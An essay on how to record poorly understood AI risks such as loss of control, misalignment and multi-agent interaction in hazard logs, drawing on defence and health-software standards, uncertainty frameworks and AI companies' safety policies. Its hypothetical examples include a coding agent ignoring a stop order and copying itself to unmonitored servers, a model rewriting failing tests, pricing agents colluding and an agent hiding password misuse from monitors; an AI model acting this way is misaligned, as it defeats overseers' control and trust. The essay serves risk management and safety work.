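# Recording poorly characterised and speculative risks in AI hazard logs

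## What a hazard log records and which AI risks do not fit it

A hazard log is an organisation's running record of what could go wrong with a system, how bad and how likely each failure is, who has to act and what they have done so far. Engineers keep such logs for aircraft, weapons and hospital software. Each hazard gets its own row, and the log stays in use from early design until the system leaves service. Some AI risks fit this format badly. Researchers take these risks seriously but have not agreed on how the harm would come about or how to measure it, and there are few past accidents to count. An engineer who tries to log one will soon find a cell they cannot fill in, and people who work on AI safety disagree about what should happen next.

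*SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), from the UK Ministry of Defence, sets out the procedure that military project teams follow. They open a log at the earliest stage of a project, update it when an incident or design change provides new information, and use it to show auditors what they decided, when and why. When they close a hazard, they keep it in the log and record the reason. The log covers conceivable accidents as well as those that have already happened, so it appears to leave room for an AI failure that nobody has yet seen.

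### Hazard logs and risk registers

A hazard log covers harm associated with one system, whereas a risk register covers anything that might upset a whole organisation's plans, from a data breach to the loss of a finance director. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out the same split in international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including positive effects, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Like ISO 31000, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, relates risk to objectives. It describes cybersecurity risk registers as feeding into a register for the whole enterprise, which supports the enterprise's objectives.

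A risk register produces a ranking. Under the UK government's security guidance, teams score each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores, so a threat with a 4 for each gets 16 out of 25, which counts as high. The *Corporate Risk Register* (2025) of Ireland's public spending auditor, the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, plots fourteen risks on a grid, none of them in the row marked catastrophic. A risk with no score can't be placed on such a grid. A hazard log can still include its suspected cause, some controls and a person responsible, so the log seems the more promising place to record a risk that nobody can yet quantify.

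### The fields of an entry

Standards differ in how much information a hazard log should contain. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Hazard Log Template* has seven columns, while the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, lists nineteen items for a full hazard tracking system. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement, lists a first amendment to that standard dated September 2023.

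The Department of Defense standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. If a brake line on a transport aircraft rubs against a bracket, the hazard is the weakened line, the cause is the rubbing, and the consequence, or "mishap", is the aircraft running off the end of the runway.

The entry then records two judgements, the hazard's severity and its likelihood. Severity has four categories. The worst, Catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The mildest, Negligible, covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that cause no lost workdays. Likelihood runs from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million), and F is for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Under the standard, failure rates are preferable where they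 exist, and verbal descriptions are acceptable where they do not. Risk is the combination of severity and likelihood, and a matrix rates each combination High, Serious, Medium or Low. If maintenance records suggest that the brake failure is unlikely but possible in the life of one aircraft, the entry gets the code 1D, which the matrix rates Serious.

Controls come next, in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is to reroute the line, which removes the hazard. A protective sleeve only makes failure less likely, a warning light only alerts the pilot to it, and training comes last. For the two worst severity categories, teams should avoid relying on training, procedures and protective equipment alone. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, no single person owns a hazard except the official with overall authority. Each control has an owner instead, perhaps the manufacturer for a design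 change and the training authority for a course. The ministry's shorter guide, *Hazard Log*, describes a status field that shows whether an entry is newly open or awaiting confirmation that the work is done. Closing an entry requires evidence, such as an inspection of the rerouted line.

Even for conventional software, people disagree about what some of these ordinary columns mean. In England, makers of health software follow a standard called DCB0129, and the health service's template for it has columns for "existing controls" and "initial clinical risk". Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by a firm that trains people to use the standard, reports that organisations fill in these two columns in very different ways. The guidance does not specify whether a control that a team adds later counts as "existing" and so lowers the initial risk.

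### What AI developers keep and what outsiders see

AI companies also keep internal registers, but outsiders rarely see them, and the public gets only a few related documents. In defence, by contrast, the American government has access to its contractors' hazard tracking systems, and British safety auditors and regulators can inspect the hazard log itself.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, counted twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. A framework is more like the front matter of a hazard log, where a team sets out its severity categories and risk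 classification scheme, than the rows.

Developers also publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and known limitations. Some publish risk reports, which contain longer arguments about how much danger the company's models pose. These documents are closer to hazard log entries, but each describes the situation on one date, so a reader cannot use them to follow a single risk from the day someone raised it to the day someone closed it. Ziosi and colleagues also describe the adoption of model and system cards as uneven, and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

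### Threat models and three awkward risks

A threat model is a stated causal path from a model's capability or behaviour to a specific harm. For example, someone with a basic science degree wants to make a known pathogen, a model corrects the mistakes that would have stopped them, and they release the pathogen. Each step gives an engineer something to test. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold at about the second step, where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. An engineer who has a path like this can fill in most of a hazard log row.

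Three other kinds of risk come without an agreed path.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. For example, staff might tell a coding agent to stop after it has already started copies of itself on servers that nobody monitors, and the copies would keep running.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer asks a model to fix software that fails its tests, and the model rewrites the tests instead. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. The programmer may notice the change and undo it, and people could lose control of an aligned model if its shutdown mechanism broke.

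Multi-agent risk arises from the interaction of several AI agents and may not be visible in any one of them. For example, two shops might let agents set their prices. If each agent learns to follow the other's increases, customers end up paying more, even though neither agent behaves oddly when its owner tests it alone. Safety engineers have methods for connected systems. The Department of Defense standard includes a hazard analysis for a "system-of-systems", which it defines as a set of interdependent systems connected to provide a given capability. The two pricing agents do not fit this definition because they interact through a market, and nobody connected them to provide a capability.

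The published frameworks reflect the difference between these risks and the biological case. In METR's table of the threat models that each company covers, weapons and cyberattacks appear repeatedly. Only three of the twelve frameworks list loss of control (Naver and xAI) or misalignment (Google DeepMind) by name. A few others have similar headings, such as autonomous replication or advanced autonomy. None of the twelve lists harm from interacting agents.

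NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address the "novel risk profiles" of AI and other recent technologies. NHS England staff held eleven focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. Every group identified areas missing from the standards, including AI governance and complex system interactions.

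### A half-empty row

Suppose a company runs its newest model as a coding agent on its own research servers before public release. The agent can edit code, start computing jobs and read internal documents. The safety team opens a hazard log entry titled "loss of control of a model used inside the company".

The heading names an outcome, but the first field is for a condition. The team can instead look for a condition that exists today and would make the outcome possible. It finds that the agent has passwords for the systems staff use to monitor and stop it. The row might then look like this.

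| Field | What the team can write | State of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| System | Coding agent, model version, internal research servers | Complete |
| Hazard | Agent holds passwords for the systems that staff use to monitor and stop it | Complete |
| Cause | Misalignment, malicious instructions hidden in a document, or a badly worded task | Guess |
| Consequence | Unauthorised jobs, deleted data, a copy of the model outside the company; wider harm unclear | Guess |
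| Severity | Catastrophic | Guess |
| Likelihood | | Blank |
| Risk level | | Blank |
| Controls | Narrower permissions, activity logs, human review of code changes, a shutdown procedure | Complete, though their effect is a guess |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure for permissions; head of security for logs and shutdown; research lead for code review | Complete |
| Status | Open | Complete |
| Closure evidence | | Blank |

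Severity is easy to guess, but the guess is not very informative. A wrecked training run could cost $10 million, which is enough for the top category. Because the scale has no higher category, a disaster that kills thousands gets the same score as ruined equipment.

Likelihood is harder to assign because there is no failure rate to look up. The team has to rely on the verbal descriptions in the Department of Defense standard, which are based on what will happen "in the life of an item". It is unclear what the item is when a company runs thousands of copies of a model for a few months and then replaces it. The standard also has no letter for "unknown", so the team has to choose one of five. With Catastrophic severity, A, B and C all give High, D gives Serious and E gives Medium. A representative of the people exposed to a High or Serious risk must formally agree before anyone accepts it, but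 the standard has no such condition for a Medium risk. The health service's matrix has the same weakness. In the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a catastrophic consequence scores from 3, "undesirable", to 5, "unacceptable", depending on the likelihood that the team cannot supply.

Testing is unlikely to provide a likelihood to enter in the log, at least for rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, a team needs that chance to fall to 0.05 when p equals one in a million, which takes about three million trials without a failure. Every trial would also have to resemble real use.

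The cause matters because it determines which controls help. Taking away the passwords helps with any of the three possible causes, while screening documents for hidden instructions helps with only one.

Closing an entry may not resolve the worry that prompted it. The team can properly close the entry once it has revoked the passwords and checked that the agent can no longer log in, but the entry covers only the narrow hazard that the team wrote down. The original worry was that staff might lose control of the model by some route, and there may be routes that nobody has listed. With a narrow entry, the log may show a closed hazard while most of the risk remains, but no one can say what evidence would close a broad one. A safety team could cite the Ministry of Defence procedure either for opening the broad entry or for holding back. The procedure has teams record whatever could conceivably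 happen, but it also warns that a poorly defined hazard is very hard to reorganise later, because the audit trail has to preserve every change.

### Five views on what to do with the row

Some would fill the blank cells with a description of what people know and do not know, instead of a score. Others would log a risk only once someone can specify and measure it. A third option, from conventional safety engineering, is the placeholder entry. A team opens one before it can state the likelihood, severity or cause, marks it as unresolved, and revisits it after a trigger (a finding or event named in advance). Others want a rule that requires an entry for certain risks whatever the evidence, rather than leaving the decision to the team. Still others would keep speculative risks out of the log and leave them to horizon scanning, a separate, organised search for early signs of risks that are not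 yet on any list.

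## Recording the state of knowledge instead of a score

When the safety team logged its coding agent, it left the likelihood cell blank. According to the first of the five views, the team should use that cell to explain why it has no figure. Perhaps nobody has the data, or the team members disagree about which event to estimate. These problems call for different work, but readers can't tell from a blank cell which one the team has. A guessed letter is worse, because a later reader may take it for a finding.

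### Four states of knowledge

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind this view in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for situations where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, through calculation or past records. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk in this sense. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can assemble such a group, usually because the case is close to unique.

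In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, asks whether the probabilities have a firm basis and adds a second question, whether people know and agree on the possible outcomes. The two questions produce a two-by-two matrix. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling 2012) explains each cell.

| State | Basis for probabilities | Grasp of outcomes | Methods Stirling recommends |
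|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Firm | Firm | Calculating expected harm and weighing it against benefits |
| Uncertainty | Weak | Firm | Intervals, scenarios, sensitivity tests, rules for best and worst cases |
| Ambiguity | Firm | Contested | Multicriteria mapping, interactive modelling, deliberation that keeps disagreements visible |
| Ignorance | Weak | Incomplete | Reversible and flexible commitments, several approaches at once |

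Under uncertainty, analysts keep the optimistic and pessimistic readings apart and write down the assumptions behind each. A sensitivity test changes one of those assumptions to see whether the conclusion survives. In multicriteria mapping, which is for ambiguity, each expert scores the options against their own criteria, and the analyst shows how the ranking changes from one expert's framing to another's. Under ignorance, the useful questions are about the commitment itself, such as how quickly a company could withdraw a model if something unforeseen went wrong. (Writing scenarios for such surprises is a job for horizon scanning.)

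Stirling's best evidence comes from energy policy, where quantitative risk assessment is unusually mature. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave very narrow uncertainty ranges or none. Across the studies, the results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. This is good evidence that single studies understate the uncertainty in their results, but it doesn't show that policymakers would have done better without figures.

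He also points to ozone depletion and to the cattle disease BSE, where the early warnings came from outside formal risk assessment. The cases were picked with hindsight, and the list omits warnings that came to nothing.

Officials have disagreed about whether an answer that comes in several versions is useful. Stirling recalls British civil servants telling him that his mapping of expert views on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, liked it. Stirling also cites the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which reports its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. A safety team could do the same by recording two engineers' estimates in a likelihood cell and explaining why they differ.

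The matrix has no objective test for which cell a hazard belongs in, which complicates adding a "state of knowledge" column to a hazard log. Stirling says that how people regard a body of knowledge is inherently subjective, so two competent engineers could put the same hazard in different cells. Each label in the column would need the name of the person who chose it and their reason.

### Where AI risks fall

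Few AI risks belong in the first cell. A company that runs a coding agent millions of times a week could count how often the agent rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the code. That count would be a good guide to the following week's as long as the model and the tasks stayed much the same, but the company would have to start counting again with each new model version.

The risk that someone uses a model to help make a known pathogen is a case of uncertainty. People agree on the harm and can list the steps that lead to it, but they have no firm basis for estimating how many novices would complete them all. Multi-agent risk is at least partly a matter of ignorance. Researchers have already identified the risk that agents will follow each other's price rises, so a team can record it. But when agents from hundreds of companies buy, book and negotiate with one another, some of the results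 may be ones nobody has listed.

Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that certain AI technologies pose deep uncertainties rather than risks, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. That may be a fair criticism of laws that sort whole technologies into risk classes, but it is too coarse for a hazard log, where one technology can produce hazards in every cell of the matrix and a single row can cover several cells. The team with the coding agent knows what the hazard is (the agent holds certain passwords), has no basis for a probability, and may not agree on which consequences would count as losing control. It therefore makes more sense to label each field than the entry as a whole.

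### What counts as loss of control

"Loss of control" appears in Californian law, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some AI companies' safety policies. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that the researchers tried to find a common definition but ended up setting definitions aside. Some of the definitions they found concern the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. Some implicitly include failures that already happen with today's systems, and others implicitly apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI.

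Suppose an agent ignores an instruction to stop and copies itself to two other servers, and an engineer finds and deletes the copies the next morning. If losing control means being unable to direct the agent reliably, the company lost control for a night, but if it means being unable to regain control, the company never lost it. People using the two definitions would agree on every fact, so further logs or tests would not settle whether the company lost control. Stirling argues more generally that ambiguity can persist even after the outcome has occurred.

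The disagreement also undermines any probability a team collects before the event. If one expert says 50 per cent, thinking of the night-time incident, and another says 0.1 per cent, thinking of permanent loss, their average of about 25 per cent does not estimate the probability of either.

Apollo Research tried to avoid the problem by starting from scenarios. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted twelve concrete scenarios and compared them by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. From this they distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but stay below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

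Apollo Research's scheme would improve a hazard log because the team could replace one entry with three, for Deviation, Bounded and Strict, and its experts would at least be estimating the same thing in each. The night-time incident would go under Deviation. An event in which people permanently lost control but survived would still not fit, because it would be too lasting for the Bounded description and not deadly enough for the Strict one. Apollo Research calls the scheme approximate.

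The team can act before settling any of this. Taking away the coding agent's passwords, for example, is sensible whichever definition the team uses. Apollo Research recommends limiting where a company deploys a system, what the system can do there and what permissions it has, partly because these limits largely avoid open questions about models' capabilities.

### What a single score leaves out

Even when everyone agrees on the outcome, a single score can hide how uncertain the outcome's probability is. Suppose hazard A has a well-founded 1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Hazard B would cause the same harm, but its chance is somewhere between 0.01 and 10 per cent, so its expected harm is between 0.1 and 100.

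If the log has room for only one number, someone has to choose it. The ordinary midpoint of B's range is about 5 per cent, which gives an expected harm of 50 and puts B well above A. But because the range spans three factors of ten, an analyst might reasonably use the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(0.0001 × 0.1), or about 0.32 per cent. That gives an expected harm of 3.2 and puts B well below A. Both choices are defensible, but a reader of the log would see only the 50 or the 3.2.

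The choice matters when the team can afford to eliminate only one of the two hazards. The table shows how much expected harm would then remain. The last column gives the largest regret, meaning how much better the team could have done if it had known B's true chance.

| Decision | If B's chance is 0.01% | If B's chance is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate A | 0.1 | 100 | 90 |
| Eliminate B | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

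A team that guards against the worst case or wants to minimise regret eliminates B, and one that aims for the best case eliminates A. Stirling suggests decision rules like these for uncertainty, and a team can apply them only if the log shows B's whole range.

The standard letter scale doesn't help much here. Under the example figures in the Department of Defense standard, hazard B's probability could be anything from Remote to Frequent, and at the worst severity its risk rating could be Serious or High.

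In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10 per cent. Very different hazards often end up in the same box, and a matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

In a simple version of Cox's example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each scale at 0.5. Hazards in the lower half of both scales are Low, and hazards in the upper half of only one scale are Medium. If more severe hazards are less likely, so that probability equals 0.75 minus severity, a hazard with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35 and expected harm 0.14, and the matrix rates it Low. A hazard with severity 0.1 has probability 0.65 and an expected harm of only 0.065, but the matrix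 rates it Medium. Every Medium hazard that follows this formula has a smaller expected harm than every Low one. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because a team would do better by tossing a coin.

The pattern is common because severe accidents tend to be rarer than mild ones. Cox could show that the matrix was wrong only because his hazards had definite probabilities and severities to compare it with. His results are therefore not an argument against using probabilities, and a reader convinced by his paper might well want more quantification. But for most speculative AI risks, nobody knows the probabilities and severities.

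### Strength of knowledge and NUSAP

Two existing notations let a team record a number along with the quality of the knowledge behind it. Terje Aven and Roger Flage set out the simpler one in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009). An analyst gives the probability and then rates the knowledge behind it as strong, medium or weak.

Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to model it accurately. It is weak if at least one of these is true: the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, the experts disagree, or the models are absent or poor. Otherwise it is medium. Hazard A would probably rate strong and hazard B weak. The coding agent would rate weak on all four criteria, since the team has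 no failure data, no expert consensus and no good model of why the agent might misuse its access, and has to assume that the agent behaves in real use as it does in tests.

In Aven's fuller scheme, a description of risk has four parts: the events, their consequences, a measure of uncertainty such as a probability, and the background knowledge that the other three are based on. A hazard log that follows this scheme includes a written account of the evidence alongside the rating. Aven also advises giving little weight to a probability based on weak knowledge, even if it is far below the organisation's acceptable limit.

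NUSAP is more detailed. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced it in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), and its name is an acronym of its five fields. The right-hand column below uses invented figures to show how the safety team might fill them in for its coding agent.

| Field | What it records | Possible entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure itself | 1 in 1,000 |
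| Unit | What the figure counts | Unauthorised use of the passwords, per model version, per year |
| Spread | The range around the figure | A factor of 30 in either direction |
| Assessment | An overall judgement of reliability | Low confidence; probably too low, as the team considered only three causes |
| Pedigree | The quality of the process that produced the figure | Data 1 out of 4; method 1 out of 4; validation 0 out of 4 |

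The unit field removes the earlier doubt about what "the life of an item" means for a model. Hazard B's range would go in the spread field. Later users of NUSAP score pedigree, the most unusual of the five fields, from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For data, 4 means a large sample of direct measurements, 1 means an educated guess and 0 means crude speculation. With this score, a reader can see that "1 in 1,000" came from a meeting rather than a test.

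Neither notation helps much in ranking speculative risks against one another, because almost every entry about misalignment or loss of control would be rated weak, with a pedigree close to zero. A manager with forty weak entries and money to work on five would still need another way to choose among them.

### The case for giving a probability anyway

Any choice the manager makes implies a view about which hazards are more likely or more harmful, even if nobody writes that view down. Defenders of quantification say it is better to write the view down so that colleagues can dispute it.

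People who want to keep a numerical score can even cite Knight. He conceded that when someone faces a single case in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person forms an estimate and acts on it as on any other probability. He thought sensible people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision puts their whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophic AI failure looks a lot like that exception, so his concession seems to apply to the very entries for which people most want to drop the number.

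Experts can also produce numbers in a disciplined way. Resources' *The Cooke Method* summarises a January 2010 article by Willy Aspinall, a risk consultant who has worked on volcanoes and earthquakes. Like Stirling, Aspinall thought that forcing experts into a consensus could do harm. He proposed quantifying their uncertainty and building it into the decision. The Cooke method does this by testing experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, but test questions for loss of control would have to come from neighbouring subjects, and it is unclear how far skill in those subjects carries over.

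*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed version of this approach for AI, adapted from methods used in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors describe a path from a feature of the system to a harm and estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. They then assign the outcome one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which range from a probability between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion. They must also log their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed, so the entry would give critics of bare scores most of what they want.

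Breaking a hazard into steps can also show a team what to do next, which the label "uncertainty" alone would not. Suppose the safety team estimates a range of 1 to 10 per cent for each of three probabilities: that its agent tries to misuse the passwords in a given year, that monitoring misses an attempt, and that a missed attempt causes serious harm. Multiplying the three gives a range from one in a million to one in a thousand. That is very wide, but the team can narrow the estimate for the second step by planting fake attempts and counting how many the monitors catch.

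The framework also includes an explicit rule for cases like hazard B, where assessors disagree. They compare their reasoning, revise their estimates if persuaded, and then use the highest remaining estimate so as not to understate the risk. Hazard B would probably be recorded at around 10 per cent, above hazard A. Everyone can at least see how the figure was chosen, but the less people know about a hazard, the higher it tends to rank, and a log with many speculative entries could have most of them at the top.

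There is still little evidence that the framework works. Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but their spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing. They accept that people are bad at telling very low probabilities apart, and that different assessors may arrive at different risk levels.

### How well the estimates hold up

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives this approach a harder test, based on a workshop with 22 experts. It calls the 2025 framework robust and defensible, but the framework's lead author also co-wrote this paper, so the praise is not independent. The difficulties it describes are more credible for the same reason.

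Many current estimates may be lower bounds, because a risk model adds up only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. The problem is worse for loss of control, which has no historical analogues and no equivalent of the shared catalogue of attack techniques that cybersecurity analysts use. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to build first. It is a poor basis for deciding that a system is safe, but a reader could easily use it that way if the log gives a likelihood band without saying that it is a lower bound.

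The steps in a path also depend on one another, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent. A coding agent capable of planning to misuse its passwords may also be unusually good at hiding the attempt. If monitoring misses 10 per cent of ordinary attempts but 80 per cent of attempts by such an agent, a team that uses the 10 per cent rate will underestimate the final probability by a factor of eight. A careful assessor could allow for this by using the conditional probabilities that the 2025 framework calls for. The assessor would still need to know the 80 per cent miss rate, though, and fake attempts planted by staff might reveal only the 10 per cent rate.

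The most basic problem is the lack of data to check the estimates against. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. The workshop participants suggested partial checks, such as testing whether the ranking of factors stays stable when the inputs change, or comparing individual steps with controlled experiments. A model could pass all of these checks and still give the wrong overall risk.

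The participants still favoured numerical estimates. They suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least an order-of-magnitude estimate, and running several models side by side. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but show the same safeguard helping most, which is often what a team needs to know. Jackson and colleagues also recommend tracking the assumptions behind each figure, along with the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it, so that a new model release or an unfamiliar kind of attack prompts a review.

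Stirling accepts that people can always assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but he rejects the idea that calculating with them can produce one objective answer. Recording a wide probability band with its assumptions and any dissenting estimates meets most of that objection, as long as everyone has the same outcome in mind. Where they don't, as with loss of control, the team has to split or define the entry before asking anyone for a probability.

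Even people committed to quantifying risk should accept another reason to record the state of knowledge alongside a number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to limited knowledge, and only the second kind gives a team something to find out. Hazard A's uncertainty is mostly due to chance. Suppose the team now thinks there is a nine in ten probability that hazard B's chance of occurring is 0.01 per cent, and a one in ten probability that it is 10 per cent. Hazard B's overall chance is then about 1 per cent, and its expected harm is about 10, the same as A's.

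Suppose too that a control costing 5 units would eliminate either hazard, and that a test costing 1 unit would reveal which kind of hazard B is. For A, the team should buy the control. For B, it should run the test first, because nine times out of ten it won't need the control. The average cost of testing first, including the small harm that remains when the team skips the control, is 1 + (0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.6 units instead of 5. If the log recorded only an expected harm of 10 for each hazard, the team would have no reason to treat them differently.

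## Logging only risks that can be specified and measured

A team can describe its ignorance carefully in every row and still fill its log with hazards that nobody can act on. People who hold the second view would therefore log a risk only once someone can explain how the harm would happen and measure whether it is getting closer. On this view, the safety team should log the risk from the coding agent's passwords, which the team can check, and leave out the broad worry about losing control.

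### The case for an admission test

Reviewing each entry leaves less time for the others. A team with ten hours a month can spend half an hour on each of twenty entries or six minutes on each of a hundred. Controls can require far more resources than reviews. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of a new system for monitoring models at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored activity uses. No company could devote that much to every risk its staff can name. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the agency's guidance on AI, warns that unrealistic expectations about eliminating risk can waste scarce resources.

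When a risk has a defined threshold, test results can prompt a decision. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, which a model would reach if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tested an unreleased model called Astra in August 2026 and concluded that it could not rule out capabilities at this level. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on Astra, and eleven days later it reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. Its policy for a Critical model was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but some training continued under the new controls, so the threshold prompted a decision but did not fully determine it.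 No test result could prompt a decision about an entry titled "loss of control of a model used inside the company", because nobody has said which result would count.

Vague entries, such as the broad one about losing control, are also hard to close. One permanently open entry is only a nuisance, but if half the log stays open, managers can no longer assume that an open entry means somebody has work to do, and urgent entries become harder to find.

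The last argument is that people fill empty cells with made-up numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a July 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They considered three ways to estimate it. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but no past cases resemble human extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. The third is expert judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could check whether the experts were good at it, since a strong record on common events is little evidence of skill with very rare ones.

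A simple calculation supports their doubt. Suppose one forecaster gives each of several hundred unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each 0.01 per cent, and none happens. If the first forecaster were right, the chance of no disaster in n cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent only after about 300 cases. Until then, the record can't rule out the first forecaster's estimates, even if they are a hundred times too high.

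But this argument supports leaving out the likelihood estimate, while the admission test would remove the whole row. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. A safety team could follow that advice by keeping the row, leaving the likelihood cell blank and taking away the agent's passwords. Their argument is also weaker against estimates for individual steps in a path to harm. For example, a team can measure the share of planted attempts that monitors catch, even if it knows little about the final outcome.

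### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five unusually explicit criteria for choosing "Tracked Categories", the areas of capability that the company measures before each major release and prepares safeguards for. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets all five.

The risk must be plausible, meaning someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. One such pathway is a novice making a known pathogen with a model's help.

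The risk must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Its biological tests cover five stages of developing a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

The risk must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

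The outcome must be net new. This excludes outcomes that the same kind of attacker could already cause, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.

Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable from then on because nobody has a feasible remedy.

According to a footnote, Meta's February 2025 framework partly informed the criteria. Meta's version had four tests similar to OpenAI's, but no separate test for measurability. Its plausibility test instead required a scenario that the company could simulate. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) calls the method "outcomes-led" because the company starts from threat scenarios and sets its thresholds by how far a model would facilitate them. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry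 body Frontier Model Forum, justifies special treatment for certain risks on similar grounds, including a credible pathway to extreme harm and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

OpenAI wrote its criteria to choose a few areas of capability, and it handles many lesser harms elsewhere. A team that applied all five criteria to a hazard log would have to delete most of its rows. A brake failure on one transport aircraft is neither net new nor severe in OpenAI's sense, but it belongs in the aircraft's log. Only "plausible" and "measurable" could sensibly serve as an admission test for a log.

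### Loss of control under the five criteria

Whether loss of control is specific and measurable enough to log depends on which version the team has in mind. The table compares three. In the first, the one-night escape, an engineer deletes the agent's copies the next morning. In the second, a single highly capable system seizes power quickly. In the third, people hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

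| Criterion | One-night escape | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | In outline | In outline |
| Measurable | Largely | Partly, through related capabilities | Not by testing one model |
| Severe | No | Yes | Yes, if it goes far enough |
| Net new | Doubtful, since computer worms already copy themselves | Yes | Doubtful, since machines have displaced workers before |
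| Instantaneous or irremediable | No | Yes | Perhaps, but only at a late stage |

The sudden version fits this rule best, and the main difficulty is measuring it. Researchers can test for some of the abilities it would require. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes tests for capabilities that a model would need to evade human control, such as self-replication, and reports that some of these capabilities are improving.

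Capability tests like these reveal less about loss of control than about biological weapons. With a biological weapon, the intention comes from a human attacker, so a team mainly needs to know how much the model would help. With loss of control, the team also needs to know whether the model would use its abilities against its developers' wishes, which a capability test doesn't measure. The test can provide reassurance about a model too weak to escape even if it tried, but it adds little once a model can copy itself.

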